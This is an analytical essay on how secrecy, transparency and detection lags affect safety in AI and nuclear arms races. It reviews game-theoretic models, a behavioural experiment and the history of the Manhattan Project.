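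Open Skies is also an imperfect test of the trade-off because the plan did not limit any weapons. The Soviet Union would have given up secrecy without saving anything on arms, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a state never accepts monitoring without a deal. A refusal also doesn't show that the proposal was sincere, since the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and leave it with the moral high ground.

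By the early 1960s satellites could photograph Soviet launch sites without Soviet permission. The superpowers later relied on such pictures to verify SALT I.

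## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

Rivals with no agreement to verify may still learn about each other's progress from spies, tests or public boasts, and this can change how carefully they work. A state that finds its rival close behind may decide it has no time for the precautions it could take if it knew it was far ahead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model also fits any other dangerous technology that greatly rewards whoever builds it first. They concluded that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This makes the teams' knowledge of their capabilities an information hazard by Bostrom's definition.

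### A race in which cutting corners buys speed

In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

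Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team loses when its rival wins safely. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with carelessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains 1 point. If μ is 2, the strongest possible team is 2 points ahead of the weakest, so a weak team may be unable to catch up however careless it is. If μ is 0.5, any team can overtake any other by dropping enough precautions.

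Suppose A has a capability of 1.5, B has 1.2, and *e* is 1. If both take full precautions, A wins with a score of 0.5 to B's 0.2, and B gets nothing. B can win by lowering its safety level to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.6 but brings a 40 per cent chance of disaster. A can retake the lead by lowering its own level to 0.8, and B can then go lower still. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. In this example, the teams reach equilibrium when A's level has fallen to 0.3. B could then draw level only by abandoning every precaution, and it would gain nothing from a certain disaster.

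### What teams do with what they know

In the first case, neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, *e* is 1 and μ is 2. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 55 per cent, but is less likely to succeed if it wins. Its average payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.49, so both teams stay at full safety.

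With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A strong team expects to win anyway, so it takes more care, while a weak team takes more risk. With two teams, each team's safety level in equilibrium is its capability divided by 1 + *e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, a team with a capability of 1.9 chooses a safety level of 0.95, and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1.

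With public information, every team knows every team's capability. The stronger team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. For example, if its lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.6. The weaker team would have to go below 0.3 to overtake it, and would then get less than 0.3 on average. If the weaker team lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.6, which is 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1.

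Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster. For two teams, the formulas are:

| What teams know | Risk when μ is low | Risk when μ is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(2*e*), if μ is below 2*e* | 0 |
| Own capability (private) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)), if μ is below 1 + *e* | (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) |
| Both capabilities (public) | 1 − μ/(3*e*), if μ is below *e* | *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) |

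Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption that a team does not know its own capability by arguing that AI research in 2013 was close to this situation. Organisations knew what resources and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That ignorance tends to disappear as a technology matures, and a team can't easily choose to keep it. For rivals who already know their own strength, the practical choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public.

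### When openness is the safer choice

Whether private or public information is safer depends on the situation. The next table shows the results of applying the rules above to four pairs of teams, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.9 and 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
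| 0.2 and 0.1 | 90% | 90% |

In the first pair, both teams are strong, and each would work carefully if it did not know how close the other was. Once they know, the leader can keep its narrow lead only by dropping nearly all its precautions. In the third pair, the leader is far ahead, but it cannot know this if each team knows only its own capability. Since its capability is only average, it takes risks in case its rival is stronger.

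Sharing information about capability is therefore dangerous when the rivals are close in capability, but keeping it private also carries a danger if the winner has low capability. Which danger is greater overall depends on the enmity between the rivals and on how much capability matters.

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
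| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Private information is safer in the first row (0.33, against 0.42 for public), but public information is safer in the last (0.67, against 0.78 for private). Lowering enmity alone does not reverse the order (second row), and lowering μ alone produces a tie.

When μ is 0.5, every team is weak. With private information and *e* at 0.5, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only a third. With public information, a team with a large lead can be much more careful. Low enmity strengthens this effect, because a team that minds losing less has less reason to try to overtake a careful leader.

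When μ is high, the race is safer with private information. The winner is then dangerous only if both teams are weak, and as μ rises, this becomes unlikely faster than a close race does. With *e* at 1, doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 33 to 8 per cent with private information, but only from 42 to 23 per cent with public information.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. It makes the race safer only when information is private and capability matters a great deal, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 per cent if μ is 2, but lowers it from 3 to about 1 per cent if μ is 5.

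Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it to themselves otherwise. They added in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which teams may need to reach an agreement. They also list building trust as one way to reduce enmity. Suppose μ is 2 and secrecy keeps enmity, *e*, at 1, so the risk is 33 per cent. Openness at the same level of enmity would raise the risk to 42 per cent, but if openness also reduced *e* to 0.5, the risk would be 23 per cent. Openness would lower the risk only if it cut *e* below about 0.76, a reduction of roughly a quarter. Nobody has measured whether openness reduces enmity that much, and some disclosures might increase it.

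### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds decisiveness, *m*, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 model. In between, a side that leads by *d* points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where exp is the exponential function.

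Decisiveness strongly affects two rivals who know they are exactly equal. If one slightly lowers its safety level, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times the reduction. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level to it. Its expected loss is half the reduction, because it has an even chance of winning and facing the extra danger itself. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of 2/(*em*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The table shows the results with *e* at 0.9.

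| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |
| Without limit | 100% | 100% |

Close rivals are more careful when a race is less decisive, which removes much of the danger of public information. With private information, the danger comes mainly from weak teams, which respond more slowly to a fall in decisiveness. A weak team is usually some distance behind its rival, so a modest fall at first barely changes what it can gain by cutting corners. In a less decisive race, the weaker and more careless side also wins more often by luck.

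Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44. Public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6. Having no information is never riskier than having private information. When *m* is 6, the formula for the no-information case gives a risk of about 5 per cent.

With other values, public information would become riskier than private information at a different level of decisiveness. At an *e* of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, the 2013 formulas put the risk at about 49.5 per cent with either public or private information, so the disadvantage of public information above an *m* of 6 must shrink again as *m* becomes very large.

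The published article contains a slip. It states that when decisiveness is unlimited, public information is riskier if μ is greater than ((*e* + 1)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*). According to the 2013 formulas, the cube should be a square, at least when μ is 1 + *e* or more. When *e* is 1, the printed threshold is 3, but public information is already riskier at a μ of 2, by 42 per cent to 33. When *e* is 0.5, the correct threshold is about 1.67, which explains why private information was safer in the second row of the earlier table. The article is still right that public information is riskier in this limit if μ is large enough.

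Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when a new technology is a refinement of an old one. They therefore favour openness about capabilities in the early stages and secrecy near the end. This would be hard to put into practice because rivals would remember what they had already learned about each other, so late secrecy would hide only what had changed since the last disclosure.

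Decisiveness is also hard to measure, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and in practice rivals would act on what they believe it is. Suppose two equal rivals are in a race with an *m* of 6, but excited reports of rapid progress lead both to believe it is 20. With *e* at 0.9, the risk of disaster rises from 63 to 89 per cent, although neither has learned anything new about the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against unfounded hype for this reason.

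The risk is higher still if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by running dangerous tests during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. At that maximum, with *e* at 0.9, μ at 1.44 and *m* at 6, the risk in the no-information case rises from about 5 to 48 per cent. Each side's precautions slow only that side, but their benefit now depends partly on what the other side does.

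### What the two models leave out

Both models hold each side's capability fixed, so a side that learns how strong its rival is cannot copy the rival's methods or spend more to catch up. The models therefore leave out enemy hazards, in which information makes a rival stronger. For example, a laboratory that publishes a test result to show how far ahead it is may also show its rival how to close the gap. The models probably make openness look safer than it is whenever a side cannot reveal its capability without revealing the methods behind it.

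Both models assume what the teams know instead of letting them choose what to disclose. In each case, both teams have the same kind of information. If teams could choose, those that disclosed would not be a random selection. A highly capable team might publish its capability hoping to discourage its rival, and the rival might then treat another team's silence as a sign of weakness. The cases also leave out spying that informs only one side.

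The teams in these models also cannot make an agreement, yet the same disclosure that worsens a race without an agreement might make one possible. A leader that learns a rival is close may decide that it cannot win safely and had better negotiate, but in the models it can respond only by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information can play a different role where agreements are possible and states can respond to each other's behaviour. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where companies decide over time when to stop advancing, the race goes further into danger when information about a rival is less timely.

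The models may also understate the danger of large gaps. With public information in the 2013 model, a longer lead always makes the race safer, because the weaker side sees no point in gambling. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which this is true only when enmity is low. When enmity is high, a larger gap increases the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that the less capable side waits to catch up before using a risky technology only under certain conditions, such as moderate hostility.

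### How people race when they can see who is ahead

Both models assume that rivals work out the best response to each other and follow it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other company.

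In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

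The winner then faced a risk of losing everything earned in the race, including the prize. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Throughout the race, players could see each side's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

The table gives a player's expected points if both sides stick to one kind of development for the whole race. The last column shows how often participants chose unsafe development from the second round onwards.

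| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

With these fixed plans, the two higher-risk versions are stag hunts. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, safe development is the better plan for a player who thinks the rival is at least 68 per cent likely to play safe. At 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance that the rival will play safe is enough. Yet participants chose unsafe development about as often in both groups, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, so the experiment did not support the main hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.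 Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race.

Some unsafe choices made sense even at 90 per cent, because players could change course between rounds. Against a rival who always played safe, a single unsafe choice was enough to win by half a step, and in a nine-round race it carried only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything.

The strongest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to follow their rival. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen unsafe as when the rival had also chosen safe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. Part of this may be because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for such differences, the estimated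 effect fell to about 1.3 times and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely significant, and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated odds of choosing it again were higher for players who were ahead. Position also depended on earlier choices, since unsafe development put players ahead, so Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading these patterns as causal.

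The experiment is most relevant to the assumption that rivals respond correctly to danger. In the models, rivals take more care when carelessness is more dangerous, but raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no visible difference to the participants. They also tended to follow a rival's unsafe choice, which fits the process Armstrong and colleagues described, in which teams lower their precautions step by step in response to each other.

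The experiment is less informative about whether a side that is far behind will give up, as it does in the public-information case of the 2013 model. In the experiment, only a winner could suffer the setback, so a player who was behind could be unsafe and face the danger only after catching up. The setback also harmed only the winner, whereas a disaster in the models harms everyone.

The experiment also did not test whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer, because both players in every pair saw everything. A test would need some pairs to race without seeing each other's progress, and players to start with different capabilities.

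## Whether seeing a rival slow down makes a joint slowdown possible

In the static race models, each team sets its precautions once, so no team can slow down in response to seeing its rival slow down. Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops advancing can never start again, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies can pause and resume. In both papers, the outcome depends on the detection lag, the time a company takes to learn that its rival has changed its conduct.

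### How far a visible race goes

The companies in *Racing to Ruin* advance at the same constant speed until they stop. A company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. As long as either company is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard is the rate at which this risk builds up, and it rises as the leading technology advances. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

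A company that is level with its rival can raise its profits by pulling ahead. In one of the paper's examples, those profits grow at a rate of β + γ/2, where β is the gain from having a better product and γ measures how strongly a lead shifts market share. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate of κ. Pulling ahead is worthwhile until the hazard catches up with the growth in profits, which happens at time

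(1/κ) log((β + γ/2)/λ₀),

where log is the natural logarithm. With β = 0.3, γ = 1, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, profits grow at 0.8 and the hazard starts at 0.2. It reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 time units.

If each company sees at once when the other stops, no race goes beyond this ceiling. If both are still racing at 3.5 and A stops, B could pull ahead, but the hazard outweighs even that gain, so B stops too. A can work this out in advance, so it can stop first without being left behind. The argument depends on prompt detection, because if B didn't notice that A had stopped, A would lose its position while B's progress continued to endanger both. It also depends on each company being sure that the other is rational.

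The ceiling can still be a dangerous place to stop. The table applies the model's formulas to the same numbers.

| Where the race ends | Time | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint stop, if both could bind themselves to it | 1.0 | 22% |
| Earliest end that competition allows | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

When both companies advance together, neither gains market share, so their profits grow at only 0.3. Both would do best to stop together once the hazard reaches 0.3, after about one time unit. But a company that expected its rival to stop then would continue alone, because its profits would still grow at 0.8. The race cannot end before 1.9, the point at which the hazard would deter even a company whose rival had made no progress. With these numbers, one stable outcome gives one company the role of stopping first, but even then both continue to 3.5.

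### When the news arrives late

*Racing to Ruin* then assumes that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A side that receives the news learns that its rival has stopped, but not when. Until then, it can't tell whether the rival is still racing or has already stopped.

To isolate the effect of the lag, the paper uses an example in which the hazard is so high from the start that each company would stop at once if it knew the other had stopped. A race would end in disaster after one time unit on average. If both stop, each gets 10 times its current rate of profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each gets 1.18 times that rate. A company that stops while its rival never finds out gets 0.74 times that rate. The next table shows what a company gets by stopping first if its rival races until it learns of the stop.

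| Average lag | Payoff from stopping first | Payoff from racing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 1.18 |

When the average lag is above 15, a company does better to race if it expects its rival to race until hearing of a stop. The same is true for the rival, so in one stable outcome neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. In another, both stop at once. When the average lag is below 15, at least one company stops in every stable outcome.

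The limit of 15 time units is long compared with the race, which lasts one unit on average. At that lag, the news has a one in 16 chance of arriving before a disaster, but stopping first still breaks even because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. Doubling the hazard would raise the limit to 35 units because racing would be worth even less.

When each company quickly learns that the other has stopped, the problem is milder. Each would like to stop second, because the second to stop gains a little ground before it hears that the other has stopped. With an average lag of 0.1, stopping second is worth about 9.5 and stopping first about 8.9. But while both hold out, each loses value at a rate of 7.5 per time unit, so waiting a tenth of a time unit loses more than stopping second gains. The paper proves that, under some conditions on profits and risk, once detection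 is fast enough, the expected distance a race runs past the ceiling shrinks towards zero as the lag does.

### When faster news destroys a joint stop

So far, each company has been sure that its rival would stop if it saw good reason to. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, each thinks the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it learns. Trust here means the probability a company assigns to its rival being rational rather than crazy.

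Rational companies can coordinate in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and wait for the other to learn that it has stopped.

If two companies agree to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If the other did stop, the downside of waiting is the extra danger before the news arrives. Faster news reduces that danger and makes waiting more tempting, so the companies need more trust to stop together. But faster news helps a company that stops first, because a rational rival will respond sooner. The minimum levels of trust are shown below, with the same payoffs as before.

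| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 8% |

With an average lag of 2, trust falls into three ranges. Below 9 per cent, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational companies may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17 per cent, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out, so an endless race becomes unlikely. At 50 per cent trust, for example, the chance that two rational companies never stop is at most about 4 per cent. When the average lag falls below about 1.1, the middle range disappears.

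Greater transparency can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better. Two companies that each put the other's chance of being rational at 8.3 per cent can stop together when the average lag is 4. If better monitoring cuts the lag to 2, each would rather wait for confirmation than stop on time, but neither trusts the other enough to stop first, so they race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about 0.56.

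These trust levels are low because the example makes racing so deadly. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, with an average lag of 2, any restraint would require trust of about 38 per cent instead of 9 per cent. The paper's illustrative numbers also break one of its stated conditions, that companies discount future profits faster than those profits grow when both advance together. The discount rate is 0.1 and the growth rate is 0.25. The payoffs used here are still finite.

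Faster detection also cannot make up for a complete lack of trust. Even if detection is immediate, a company in this example will stop first only if it thinks there is at least about a 5 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

### Pausing, resuming and keeping pace with safety

If a rival that has stopped development can resume it, it can punish the other side for breaking an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible, so this punishment is impossible. But the ability to resume also removes the ceiling on racing, because threats to resume can prolong a race as well as prevent one.

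Fudenberg and Koh wrote their second paper after leading AI executives had publicly called for pacing. In it, each company can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety work raises the safe level of capability at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. Both companies face a hazard only while the more advanced one is above this level, and a pause doesn't end the hazard until safety work catches up. Pacing means that both companies stay exactly at the safe level, advancing at speed *g*.

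A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β (not the β in the ceiling formula). Both companies discount future profits at rate *r*. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ above the safe level, with α = 0.20, β = 0.15, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.10. If each company sees the other's progress immediately, there are two boundaries.

- Below λ = (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.025, joint pacing cannot last, because both companies would get more from a race.
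- Up to λ = (1 − *g*)α = 0.10, pacing and racing are both stable. Above 0.10, pacing is still stable but a plan of always racing is not.

The boundaries follow from the payoffs. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times current profits, or 13.3 times. A race that starts level is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + λ) times current profits, where λ is the hazard. This is 12.5 times at a hazard of 0.03 and 9.1 times at 0.06.

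A joint slowdown may have to begin early. If two equally capable companies are already above the safe level, they must stop advancing and remain in danger until safety work catches up. They will do so only if they are less than about 2.9 units of capability above that level at a hazard of 0.06, or less than about 0.6 units at 0.03. Otherwise, both prefer to keep racing.

### How long progress can stay hidden

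AI companies usually have internal systems that the public has not seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a system and deploying it. In their model, a system earns no profit, poses no danger and is invisible to the rival until it is deployed.

To sustain pacing, each company paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with the other doing so, and otherwise races for good. A company that cheats at full speed builds a hidden lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can notice. The rival then races too, but cannot close the gap, because both are now moving at the same speed. Counted from the moment when the cheater's faster progress first reaches the market, cheating is worth

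B(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(*r* − α + β*g* + λ)*s*) d*s* + exp(β(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫_L^∞ exp(−(*r* − α + β + λ)*s*) d*s*.

The first integral covers the period when the rival's deployed systems still reflect pacing. This period lasts for *L* because the rival's response also takes that long to reach the market. The second integral covers the race that follows, in which the cheater keeps its lead. In the middle range of hazards, pacing is stable exactly when B(*L*) is at most the value of pacing, which is 13.3 here (Proposition 4 in the paper).

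At a hazard of 0.06, B(*L*) is 28.6 − 19.5 exp(−0.035*L*), which reaches 13.3 when *L* is about 7.0. At a hazard of 0.03, B(*L*) is 200 − 187.5 exp(−0.005*L*), which reaches 13.3 when *L* is about 0.9.

| Hazard (λ) | Value of a race that starts level | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | None |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 14.0 |
| 0.10 or more | 6.7 or less | Any |

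When the danger is greater, the bargain can survive a longer lag in detecting cheating, because a cheater can profit from its lead only above the safe level, where a disaster would end its profits too. At a hazard of 0.03, a race is only slightly worse than pacing, so a small lead makes cheating worthwhile. It has to raise the cheater's profits during the later race by about 7 per cent, which takes 0.9 time units to build. At 0.06, the lead has to raise those profits by about 69 per cent, which takes seven time units. At 0.10 or above, no lead is worth the danger, and each company would keep pace with safety even if it never learned that its rival had broken the bargain.

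Faster safety work can help more than faster detection. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.03 would rise from 0.9 to about 16. The companies would then give up less growth by pacing, and a cheater would pull ahead by 0.2 units of capability per time unit instead of 0.5.

A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. With any positive lag, joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium, however great the hazard. If A will race past the safe level whatever B does, B cannot reduce the danger by slowing down. As in a stag hunt, each company's best choice still depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies could shorten the lag.

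### What the results depend on

Both papers assume that the companies know the hazard. Real rivals may disagree about it, and their disagreement can break a bargain that would hold if they shared an estimate. With a lag of 5, two companies that both put the hazard at 0.06 could slow down together. If one of them privately thinks it is 0.03, that company will expect to gain by cheating, even though its rival has kept the bargain and intends to keep it.

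The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also exists only if the danger ends when development does. If a technology stays dangerous after everyone stops, stopping only keeps the hazard from growing. A company that already faces severe danger then has less to lose by continuing. In the earlier example, the hazard never grows fast enough to outweigh the extra profit from pulling ahead, so there is no ceiling.

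Pacing deployed systems is safe only if internal systems can't cause a disaster before deployment. Even when both companies honestly keep their deployed systems at the safe level, their internal systems are ahead of it by *gL*, which is 3.5 units of capability with a lag of 7.

The companies in these models care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took wider losses into account. Both papers mention competition between the United States and China only in footnotes, as a case to which the results might apply. A government has more to lose from a disaster than future profits, which favours restraint. But it may also fear that a rival with a large enough lead could dominate it permanently. In the models, a company that falls behind earns less but never loses outright, so states might need much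 faster detection than companies facing the same hazard.

The argument for the ceiling extends to more than two companies, but the results on lags and trust cover only two. A separate model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how more competitors might affect the risk. Each AI laboratory chooses once how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. It bears only part of the danger it adds, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. In an illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. A common rule would reduce it to 6 per cent. These figures depend on an assumed 75 per cent risk at full speed, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

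Gan also found that a slowdown by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. If the prize is small enough relative to what every surviving laboratory keeps, rivals may speed up in response to a modest slowdown.

### A rival's strength and a rival's conduct

In the static models, a race can become more dangerous when close rivals learn how close they are. The companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can start level and know it, yet with a hazard of 0.06 and a lag of less than 7, they can both keep to the safe speed and avoid any danger. This is possible because each can see in time whether the other has kept to that speed, and respond if it has not.

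Both results can be right because they concern different situations. In the static models, rivals learn how strong they are but cannot make their own restraint depend on each other's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each rival learns whether the other is still pacing. A long detection lag makes the second situation more like the first, since a company that will learn of a breach only after it matters has little reason to hold back. A state could therefore reasonably want to know whether its rival's largest projects are running while preferring that neither side publish its test scores.

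It is hard to reveal a rival's speed without also revealing its strength. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company learns its rival's speed by observing its capability over time, so it learns the rival's strength too. The news in *Racing to Ruin* reveals only that the rival has stopped. At the opposite extreme, Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. But this would also give the findings to foreign rivals, which is the enemy hazard that makes states secretive.

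The size of its lead also affects whether a leader will wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement, the leader holds back while the company behind races until it catches up. At a hazard of 0.06, a leader at the safe level will accept this if its lead is less than about 3.4 units of capability. With a larger lead, it does better to keep racing. A large lead, which makes a race safer in the 2013 static model, can therefore prevent a slowdown here, because the leader would have to give it up.

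## What secrecy and misjudgement did in three past arms races

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company that learns its rival has stopped will often stop too, but real rivals have sometimes carried on. In November 1944 American investigators found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, and the United States kept building its own. For this race and two later ones, historians can now compare what each side believed with what was true, and ask whether better information would have slowed the race.

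### The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1945

Germany gave up on developing a bomb in 1942, but the Allies had good reasons to fear one. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938. According to HistoryNet, the Allies also knew that German research on uranium had begun two years before their own. And the Germans quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which their physicists wanted for a reactor, after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it.

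German scientists misjudged the race too. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how a group of them, interned after the war, believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. Both sides therefore thought Germany was winning, which gave the Allies, but not the Germans, a reason to hurry. News of Germany's failure might have reassured the Allies, but news of the American project might have pushed Germany to try harder.

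Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, writes that the United States discovered in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. The best evidence came from the Alsos Mission, a team that followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German scientists and their papers. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that documents found in Strasbourg in November 1944 proved Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. This was eight months before the first American test, according to the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Questions about the German project could have revealed the American one, so one investigator received only a limited briefing before he questioned captured Germans, according to The New York Review of Books.

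The scientist Joseph Rotblat, who had begun his work on the bomb in Britain, believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that he never envisaged the Allies using theirs, even against Germany. He came to doubt that his work was justified, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes him as saying that he resigned as soon as he learned, towards the end of 1944, that Germany had abandoned its project long before.

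Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a Pugwash history blog. Security officials had a thick file accusing him of spying. The authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, according to the Digital Commonwealth record of an interview with him. Secrecy kept his argument from the colleagues it was most likely to persuade. But secrecy doesn't explain why the project continued, because the people in charge had the same intelligence about Germany.

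They also had other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was not over, and the United States had already built the enormous plants that produced the explosive. The Soviet Union may have mattered as well. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave him a "disagreeable shock" by remarking that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The historian Barton Bernstein has questioned whether this memory is accurate. But Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, finds that the fear of a German bomb was fading from 1943, as Germany began to lose, and that many of the project's scientists were starting to worry about what would happen after the war.

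By late 1944 the Allies had proof from captured documents that Germany had failed to build a bomb, but this did not slow the American project. Such proof might have mattered more in 1942, before the United States had built its plants and while it was still recruiting scientists who feared Hitler. At that point, however, Germany had no reason to offer proof to its enemies, and they would have had little reason to believe it.

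American intelligence then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, overestimating how long it would take to build a bomb. Houghton reports a consensus that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, which was almost four years too late.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

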